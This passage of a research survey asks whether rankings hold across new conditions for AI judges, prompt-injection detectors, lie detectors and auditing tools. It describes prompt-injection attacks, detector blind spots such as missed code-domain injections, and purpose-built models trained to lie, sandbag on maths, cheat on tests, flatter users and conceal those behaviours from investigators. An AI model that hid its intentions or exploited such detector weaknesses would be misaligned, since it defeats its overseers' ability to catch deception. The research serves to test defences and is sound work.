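More prompts can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes between nine strong systems from 2025. Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the voters' ranking was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

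Voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched it in 22, typically with only 25 verdicts per pair. Judges can therefore do well within a fairly narrow range of quality, although these 23 pairs weren't very close, since the preferred system won at least 60% of the votes. Opus, Sonnet and Luna never settled on the voters' preference for between 26% and 70% of the pairs at the sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

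The judges' errors depended on which company had made the system. Compared with the voters, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, Opus and Sonnet scored them 0.07 to 0.10 higher, and Haiku and Flash-Lite scored them about 0.11 lower. The voters' bottom three systems all came from Anthropic, so overrating them made the ranking much less accurate, while underrating them did little harm. In a set where the voters put Anthropic's systems at the top, the opposite might hold, which could change which judges look best. If the systems varied widely in quality, a bias of this size would matter less because it would seldom outweigh the difference in quality.

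Han and Kim didn't test the judges on systems with a wider spread in quality, so their results can't show whether the order of the judges changes with that spread. τ is also imprecise with only nine systems. The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from four of the 36 pairs, and every judge's τ was within the range that randomly placed errors would produce. Luna's low score may be partly due to its settings, since it ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning.

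## Safety judges and prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar inputs

A *safety judge* is a program that reads a request and a model's reply and labels the reply harmful or harmless. Some judges are classifiers trained for the task, and others are general language models given grading instructions. Researchers use them to measure how often attacks on AI models succeed, so the success rates reported in papers usually come from a judge.

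A *prompt-injection detector* checks the input instead. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user or developer didn't ask for. The detector tries to recognise such text and block it before it reaches the model. Both kinds of program read only text, unlike some detectors in the next section, which read a model's internal activations.

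### The share of attacks

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither depends on how common attacks are. Accuracy does, and this is enough to reverse a ranking, as two invented detectors show:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy when half the inputs are attacks | 95% | 89.75% |
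| Attacks missed, out of 100 among 10,000 inputs | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms on the other 9,900 | 495 | about 50 |
| Total errors | 500 | about 70 |

Detector A is more accurate on the balanced set but makes about seven times as many errors as the other detector when only 1% of inputs are attacks. A has the higher accuracy only if attacks make up more than 23% of inputs. The calculation is the same as for the essay graders, with attacks and harmless inputs in place of the two kinds of essay.

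Counting errors this way treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Among the 10,000 inputs, A catches 15 more attacks than B but raises about 445 more false alarms. A is still the better choice if a missed attack is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a model that can make payments but less so for one that only summarises news.

*Precision*, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, also depends on the share of attacks. It is 95% for A and 99% for B on the balanced set, and 16% for A and 62% for B when 1% of inputs are attacks. But B has the higher precision at any given share of attacks, because its ratio of recall to false-positive rate is higher (160, compared with 19 for A).

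Most detectors produce a score and flag everything above a threshold. Raising A's threshold would lower both its recall and its false-positive rate, and A might catch more attacks than B when their false-positive rates are equal. *AUROC*, a common metric that doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all harmless inputs, so it can favour a detector that does worse at the thresholds people would use.

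### Safety judges on the results of attacks

Safety judges can score well on the data researchers use to validate them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies from the validation data of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models had a precision of 81% to 94% but a recall of 6% to 65%.

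*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the replies that attacks produce, which can differ from validation data in three ways. Attacks can distort a model's writing, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others. The study used 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models and five types of attack, the simplest of which sends the plain request. It compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with 6,642 human labels. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They counted a reply as compliant even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a judge that checked whether the instructions were usable would score lower.

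On a balanced set of 2,746 replies, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance) depending on the attack.

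These accuracies are probably much lower than the judges would achieve on all the replies that attacks produce. Most attacks fail, so to avoid labelling thousands of plain refusals, annotators labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The harmless half of the balanced set therefore consists entirely of StrongREJECT's false alarms. Judges tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

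This selection could also distort a ranking of the judges. An exact copy of StrongREJECT would flag every reply in the balanced set and score 50%, however good it was at recognising refusals. A judge that resembles StrongREJECT is therefore at a disadvantage against one that makes different mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* focuses on how far accuracy falls and doesn't conclude whether the best judge stays the best. Small differences between the judges would be hard to interpret anyway, because the balanced set has about 137 replies for each pairing of model and attack, so a judge's accuracy on one pairing has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even the 13-point gap between the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on Llama and on Gemma is only about twice the gap's standard error.

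The judges' errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, and the attack with the highest rate fell to the lowest. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply it gets, which favours attacks that make many attempts. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmless reply, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one out of 20.

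The study offers two new test sets. *ReliableBench* keeps the 41 requests whose replies are easiest to judge, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This should make comparisons of attacks more reliable, but the set would be poor for choosing a judge because it leaves out the cases on which judges are most likely to fail. *JudgeStressTest* contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly, so those judges average 25% or less on it. A new judge that guessed at random would beat them, so the set can't fairly compare new judges with the four used to build it.

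Judges can also fail on replies that no attack has distorted. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests common safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Changing only the style of the replies moved a judge's error rate by up to 24 percentage points, or about 12 of the 50 replies in one category. *Judge Reliability Harness* presents a tool for testing judges on edited replies. In its preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, including one on safety, performance varied substantially between judges, tasks and types of edit, and no judge was reliable across all tasks and types of edit.

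### Prompt-injection detectors in new domains

The evidence about rankings is more direct for prompt-injection detectors. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared seven detectors, including three they trained themselves on the same 27,093 examples. The simplest of the three, TF-IDF with logistic regression, gives each word and pair of neighbouring words a weight and adds up the weights. The other two are language models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3, with further training as detectors. Shire and Kim trained each language model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

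The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5. The last four rows are false-positive rates, where lower is better.

| | DeBERTa | DistilBERT | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary held-out data | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| F1, new domains | 0.960 | 0.889 | 0.951 |
| False positives, ordinary inputs | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
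| False positives, security topics, collected | 31% | 46% | 46% |
| False positives, security topics, purpose-written | 48% | 48% | 33% |
| False positives, altered formats | 81% | 78% | 79% |

DeBERTa stays first in the new domains, but DistilBERT and TF-IDF change places. The domains are medicine, law, finance and computer code, each with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts:

| Domain | Recall, DistilBERT | Recall, TF-IDF | False positives, DistilBERT | False positives, TF-IDF |
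|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 91.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

On average, DistilBERT blocks just as much harmless legal text as TF-IDF, although its rate varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). DistilBERT also misses attacks in code, a weakness TF-IDF largely avoids. The two detectors therefore share one weakness, although Shire and Kim describe them as failing in opposite ways.

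The reversal comes entirely from code. DistilBERT's accuracy is higher in the other three domains, by about 0.6 points on average, while TF-IDF leads by 25 points on code. If the other three domains were equally common, TF-IDF would have the higher overall accuracy once code made up more than about 2% of inputs. A company that tested both detectors without any code would slightly prefer DistilBERT, which would miss more than half of the attacks of this kind on the company's programming assistant. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each domain, while the harmless texts came from existing collections, so DistilBERT's recall on human-written attacks in the code domain could be quite different.

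The other four detectors were ready-made. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI specialise in prompt injection, while PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have broader safety training. These four rank in the same order by F1 in the new domains as on ordinary data. Across all seven detectors, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, so DistilBERT's fall is an exception in a mostly stable order. Shire and Kim advise against comparing the ready-made detectors with the ones they trained, because the thresholds were set differently.

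### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A detector also has to let through harmless requests about security, such as a question about why a certain kind of instruction is risky. Shire and Kim tested this with 600 prompts written for the purpose and 872 selected by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions. A different detector did best on each set. TF-IDF had the lowest false-positive rate on the purpose-written prompts (33%, against 48% for both neural detectors), while DeBERTa had the lowest on the collected prompts (31%, against 46% for the other two). Both leads, of about 15 points, are well above the standard deviations between training runs, which were 5 to 9 points.

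The difference grew after Shire and Kim tried to fix the problem by adding 419 purpose-written harmless prompts about security to the training data and retraining the neural detectors. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on purpose-written test prompts but stayed at 31% on collected ones. DistilBERT's fell from 48% to 1% on the purpose-written prompts and from 46% to 39% on the collected ones. The retrained DistilBERT therefore has a much lower false-positive rate than the original DeBERTa on purpose-written prompts (1% versus 48%) but a higher one on collected prompts (39% versus 31%).

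This is probably because the new training prompts resembled the purpose-written test prompts. A developer who wrote the training and test prompts with the same method would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Shire and Kim didn't test whether adding collected prompts to the training data would lower the rate on collected test prompts.

To test altered formats, they changed how attacks and harmless security prompts were presented, for example by surrounding them with other text. All three of their detectors flagged about four in five of the harmless prompts. DeBERTa had the lowest false-positive rate on ordinary inputs and the highest here, but the three rates are within 3 points of each other, less than the variation between training runs. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had far lower rates, 33% and 22%, partly because they flag less of everything. Both caught fewer than half of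 the attacks in the ordinary data.

### Thresholds and rare attacks

Changing only the threshold can move a detector several places in the ranking. At its default threshold of 0.5, ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 0.910 in the new domains, below TF-IDF's 0.951. At 0.002, the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data, it reached 0.962, level with DeBERTa. The lower threshold also raised its false-positive rate on security prompts from 22% to 32%.

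Shire and Kim found no threshold at which the detectors they trained had both an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the collected security prompts. The lowest false-positive rates that met the F1 condition were 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for TF-IDF and 28% for DistilBERT. DeBERTa gave nearly a third of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also miss many attacks.

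Shire and Kim also report that the ranking of DeBERTa and DistilBERT reverses at low false-positive rates. DeBERTa has a slightly higher overall AUROC (0.998 to 0.997), but DistilBERT leads 0.937 to 0.850 when AUROC is restricted to false-positive rates below 10%. This reversal would matter a great deal in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT catches 96.3%. Recall cannot fall as the false-positive rate rises, so DeBERTa's restricted AUROC should be at least 0.88 on the same data.

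When attacks are rare, most alerts from even the better detector are false. With one attack per thousand inputs, Shire and Kim calculate a precision of 7.0% for DeBERTa and 3.8% for DistilBERT. DeBERTa's precision is also higher when one input in ten is an attack, at 89% versus 81%.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct the share of harmful replies that it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the share of replies that the judge flags, q₁ its *sensitivity* (another name for recall) and q₀ its *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The estimate of the true share is

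θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 20% of replies are harmful. It flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the replies, more than twice the true share. The formula corrects this to (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 20%.

In practice, the evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from a *calibration set*, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the new data, but it allows the share of harmful replies to differ, which some other corrections do not. One common alternative subtracts the judge's overestimate on the calibration set from its estimate on the new data. If half the calibration replies are harmful, the judge flags 60% of the whole set, an overestimate of 10 percentage points. Subtracting 10 points from 42% gives 32%,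 well above the true 20%.

The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that sensitivity and specificity often change. If a new attack produces strange replies and the judge flags 40% of the harmless ones instead of 30%, it will flag 50% of all replies, and the formula will give 33%. The calibration set should therefore come from the same attacks and models as the new data. It must also include replies the judge cleared, because labels on flagged replies alone can measure its precision but not its sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length and style of replies could affect the judge differently in different datasets, and suggest correcting separately for each group of replies, such as short and long ones.

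Their experiments don't test this assumption on real data. On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they tested, but the calibration and test data were random parts of the same set of votes. Their simulated shift changed only the share of correct answers. The correction also needs enough human labels to be worthwhile. On Chatbot Arena, estimating the win rate directly from the same number of human labels would have given a lower variance than correcting any of the seven judges they examined.

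The choice of judge still matters after correcting the bias, because some judges' corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample than others'. With n replies and known error rates, the variance is p(1 − p)/[n(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²]. If detectors A and B served as judges, A's corrected estimate would have about 19% less variance than B's when half the cases are harmful. But when 1% are harmful, B's variance would be less than a third of A's.

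## Lie detectors and auditing tools tested on purpose-trained models

People can read an attack or a harmful reply and label it, and those labels can be used to test prompt-injection detectors and safety judges. Reference answers are harder to get for *lie detectors*, which should flag a model's statement when the model believes the opposite, and for *auditing tools*, which help an investigator find out whether a model has a hidden behaviour, such as subtly favouring one country's interests. Real cases with a known answer are scarce for both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples of strategic deception that a convincing test would need.

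Researchers therefore create their own cases. They may instruct or pressure a model to lie, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a specialised dataset until it shows a chosen behaviour. They call the result a *model organism*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The artificial part of such a test is the model under study. If fine-tuning makes a hidden behaviour easier to find with some methods than with others, the ranking of methods may not hold for a model that developed the behaviour another way.

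### Reading activations and asking questions

A *linear probe* takes a model's activations for each token at a given layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. To score a whole conversation, the probe has to combine the token scores. One simple version averages them and converts the average into a probability:

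p = σ((θ·a₁ + θ·a₂ + … + θ·a_S)/S), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the list of weights, a₁ to a_S are the activations at each token, and S is the number of tokens. If four tokens score −1, −1, 4 and −1, their mean is 0.25, so p is 0.56. A probe that uses only the highest score would give 0.98, and one that uses only the last token would give 0.27. An *attention probe* learns a second list of weights, which determines how much each token counts in the average.

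Other detectors rely on questioning the model directly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried two main ways of doing this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. One adds "Did you lie?" to the end of the conversation and has the model answer yes or no. The other shows the model a transcript and asks whether the assistant in it was lying. The transcript version worked better, perhaps because a model playing a part avoids breaking character.

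### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The training data were about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. The test data were six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, which were either given grading instructions or fine-tuned on the same synthetic data.

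On average, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.916, slightly below the 0.929 of Llama 3.3 70B with grading instructions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the model's activations scored slightly higher than the model with instructions (0.887 versus 0.877). The probe requires almost no extra computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

The ranking also varied between the two datasets that McKenzie and colleagues kept entirely out of development. On Aya Redteaming, a set of natural prompts, the probes clearly beat every rival except those based on Llama 3.3 70B. On Mental Health, the probes lost to nearly every rival, and the researchers don't know why. If one team tested only on Aya Redteaming and another only on Mental Health, they could reach opposite conclusions.

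A little realistic training data also changed the ranking. After further training on labelled examples from the development parts of the other four datasets, the probes overtook the 70B model with instructions. As few as 32 examples noticeably improved the probes. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned rivals these examples, so we can't tell whether probes benefit more than other methods. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and the test data, which favours any method that learns to match GPT-4o's labels for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

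### Lies on request and lies from training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lie detectors on prompted lies and on lies from fine-tuned models. For prompted lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct instruction. For trained-in lies, they built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some adapt their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it, and others deliberately do badly at maths or have another hidden behaviour.

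They tested four detectors. The table gives each one's median balanced accuracy on trained-in lies, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The reasoning the model writes before its reply | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations from a conversation that includes "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions | 0.50 |

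On prompted lies from the same underlying models, the three detectors other than the judge had medians between 0.81 and 0.85. The gap between them was at most 0.04, compared with 0.15 on trained-in lies. Their order on prompted lies would have been a poor basis for choosing between them, whether or not it reversed on trained-in lies.

Testing on prompted lies also made progress look more hopeful. Across 31 models, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with Spearman correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The drop in performance on trained-in lies shows that this improvement doesn't make a detector reliable on other kinds of deception.

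In a further experiment that helps explain the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted models to behave like those fine-tuned to hide what they know about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe still worked well on the prompted models, so fine-tuning seems to make it fail. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed even without fine-tuning, so this kind of lie was enough to cause them to fail.

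The judge's first place is weak evidence of how well it would do on a real case. Cooney and colleagues designed the models to reason openly about their hidden behaviour and deny it only in the reply, and they acknowledge that this favours a detector that reads the reasoning. The detector would lose that advantage if a model also concealed its intentions in its reasoning. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about labels in general. If researchers count only deception that appears in the written reasoning, their test can't show whether a detector also catches deception that the model leaves out of it.

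### Is the model lying?

Training a model to say false things doesn't guarantee that it knows they are false. Smith and colleagues compare some trained behaviours to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators by instinct. In their example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may just be producing a learned response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Or it might have learned that the name changes which answer is right.

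Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes a setting of this kind. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reuses part of the benchmark, researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger could be a man's first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. If such a model has no belief that contradicts its answer, a correct lie detector should not flag the answer as a lie, but the benchmark would count this as an error. A detector that flagged the answer because of some other effect of the fine-tuning could then rank above the correct one.

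Prompted lies can also be hard to label. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Its reply described the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, telling Gemini in a prompt that it was the model Qwen seemed to change its belief about its identity, so it may have been honestly mistaken when it then said it was Qwen.

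Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also found that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, on which several of these families are based, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviours on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions. Confessions from its fine-tuned versions are therefore weak evidence that they have those goals or behaviours.

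To check their own models, they used new tasks where the secret would affect the answer but the prompt didn't ask about it. The gender models showed the intended behaviour on 60% to 78% of these prompts, and the models that underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence of a belief than a false statement alone, but Cooney and colleagues point out that it is circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test that includes only verified lies will therefore leave out the ones hardest to detect.

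### New kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues report that Liars' Bench found detectors generalise poorly from one kind of lie to another. They wondered whether this was because researchers had trained the detectors on lies that models wouldn't naturally produce. To test this, they collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, denying an ability or giving a false explanation for an answer. Most of the lies were responses to pressure or conflicting instructions from models that hadn't been trained to lie. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?".

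Fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds, the fine-tuned detector reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the same model without fine-tuning, and larger models with only a prompt often did better. Testing it only on familiar kinds of lie would therefore greatly overstate its advantage. More variety in the training data didn't help. Detection transferred mainly between settings that looked alike, for example from models denying they could draw with text characters to models underperforming at chess.

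The labels are uncertain here too. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a reply as a lie when it contradicted what the model had said under neutral conditions. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed. The fine-tuned detectors may therefore have partly learned to detect changed answers rather than lies.

### Auditing tools and training methods

Uncertainty about what a model believes matters less for auditing tools, because an investigator can find a behaviour whether or not the model knows about it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations.

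The models learned each behaviour either from conversations in which the assistant shows it or from 40,000 invented documents that describe the assistant as having it. Because the models readily disclosed their behaviours when asked, they received one of two kinds of further training to prevent this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to imitate replies that reveal nothing. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised replies that disclosed the behaviour, which made the models less likely to disclose it. Combining 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

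The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it could only chat with the model and set its instructions, and Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. They ran this 16 times for every model and tool. *White-box* tools use the model's internals, while *black-box* tools use only its inputs and outputs. Here are the overall results for the default agent and some of the tools:

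| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Default agent, no extra tool | – | 35.5% |
| Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply. Some versions of these three tools add a helper, another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than the default agent. Petri supplies transcripts from an automated search for bad behaviour. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

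The other white-box tools include *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into interpretable features, and *activation oracles*, models that describe activations in words. Whether the white-box tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The table compares the five white-box tools' average with the default agent.

| Behaviour taught with | Secrecy training | White-box tools against default |
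|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | SFT | About level |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The ranking reverses between groups, which an overall average would hide. Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools and the default agent score within half a point of each other. A researcher would conclude that white-box tools help if they tested only the models taught with documents and SFT, but that the tools do harm if they tested only the KTO models.

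Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models, all with SFT secrecy training, so the tools may suit those models better. This could explain part of the difference.

The top-ranked tool changed less than the rest of the ranking. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. It may do well on these models because continuing plain text resembles the format of the training documents. On the models trained on conversations with KTO, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse.

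Which agent does better can also depend on the hidden behaviour. The agent with Petri's transcripts found the tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. It found a strong concern with animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. Agents with access to Petri spent less effort on their own questions and often followed up suggestions from Petri that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour, such as a drive for self-preservation.

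Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour. For a model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output of programming problems, but the agent still didn't work out what the model was doing. Tools can therefore rank differently depending on whether they are scored on the evidence they produce or on the agent's final guess.

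### Traces of narrow training

The example of text completion suggests that the training method can give one kind of tool an advantage. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied a more direct case. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 ordinary texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For token position j, the average difference is

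δ(j) = average of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Here h_tuned(j) and h_original(j) are the two models' activations at a middle layer. Minder and colleagues used only the first five positions of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They converted the differences into words to see which words the differences favoured. They also added a scaled-up difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

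For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the favoured words included "culinary". Amplifying the difference made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text on the science of cakes. This reveals the training subject even though the request wasn't about baking.

To test how much this helps an investigator, they had agents based on GPT-5 try to identify what 33 model organisms had learned. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject. An agent that had the activation differences and could ask five questions scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms and at least 4 on 30%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%.

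The exception was a group of models trained to play a guessing game with a secret word. Agents without the activation differences did very well on these because the models readily disclosed that they had been trained on the game. The advantage of the white-box method therefore also depends on how well the models conceal their training.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so the model can predict them better if its activations are always shifted towards that subject. When they removed this shift, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that the shift was harmful outside the fine-tuning data.

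If this is right, more varied training should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues held the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged above grade 2. The lowest possible grade is 1, so the activation differences could then raise the average by at most one grade.

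But some models also learned the false facts less well when the data included web text. The loss was largest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline with only 4,000 added texts. Grades may therefore have dropped partly because there was less to discover. In a separate test, ordinary chat training left few or no traces, which is clearer evidence that the traces depend on narrow training.

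*AuditBench* fits this explanation only partly. When the secrecy training used SFT, white-box tools helped on the models trained on documents but gave no clear benefit on those trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the changes from the behaviour training fixed during the secrecy training, so any traces of the documents should mostly have survived KTO as well. But on the document-trained models with KTO, the white-box tools did worse than the default agent, which the traces don't explain.

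### The case for purpose-trained models

The main argument for model organisms is that researchers know what they were trained to do. In an earlier study that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model trained to have one. Nobody could have said which teams were right if the objective had not been known. Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, but an automated agent can repeat it from scratch as often as needed.

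Purpose-trained models also let researchers change one thing at a time. *AuditBench* holds a hidden behaviour fixed and varies only the training. Cooney and colleagues compared a prompted and a trained version of the same lie, and so found that fine-tuning defeats their probe. Both comparisons would be hard to make with models found in the wild. Researchers can therefore find a reversal using purpose-trained models even if none of the models closely resembles a real case.

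*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a varied set of dishonest models. Sheshadri and colleagues argue for testing across many training methods because nobody knows which one best matches future models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a model organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour. If a tool still performs best on varied models trained with mixed data, its lead is less likely to result from how researchers made the models.

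## How to test whether a ranking survives realistic conditions

Few of these comparisons were designed to test whether a ranking of evaluation methods carries over to new conditions. In many, the loss, the tuning or the list of methods changed along with the data, and some apparent reversals were no larger than the noise. A dedicated test would change one thing at a time and use enough cases to distinguish a real reversal from chance.

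### The procedure

1. State the decision that the ranking is for, and fix the loss before looking at any results. Changing the loss was enough to reverse the order of QLD and GA-AMLS, two methods for estimating rare outputs, on identical estimates.
2. Describe the target distribution. This requires a sample of real cases, even unlabelled ones, and a list of the kinds of input, model and error in it with their rough shares. Comparing the list with the test data shows what the test data lack.
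3. Run every method on the same cases under every condition, with the same computing budget. When each method gets its own cases, as the evaluators of chat systems did with their close pairs, a difference between methods may come from the cases.
4. Tune the methods on none of the test conditions. Tuning includes setting thresholds, wording prompts and choosing between versions of a method. A held-out condition also has to differ from the development data in the way that real use does, which Wu and Hilton's held-out distributions of independent tokens did not.
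5. Report every method's error under each condition, its worst error and the spread between its best and worst.

The last step matters because an average can hide a failure. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify images and videos, recommend judging a detector of AI-generated media by its weakest relevant environment. In the notation used earlier for the error of method m on distribution d, this is

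E_worst(m) = max over d of E(m, d)

where d covers the conditions that could occur in use. The table gives the accuracy of five image detectors from the results they collected, first on images from unfamiliar generators and then on images with unfamiliar subject matter.

| Detector | New generators | New subjects | Mean | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGI-Holmes | 91.8 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 18.2 |
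| CoDA | 91.0 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 77.7 | 13.3 |
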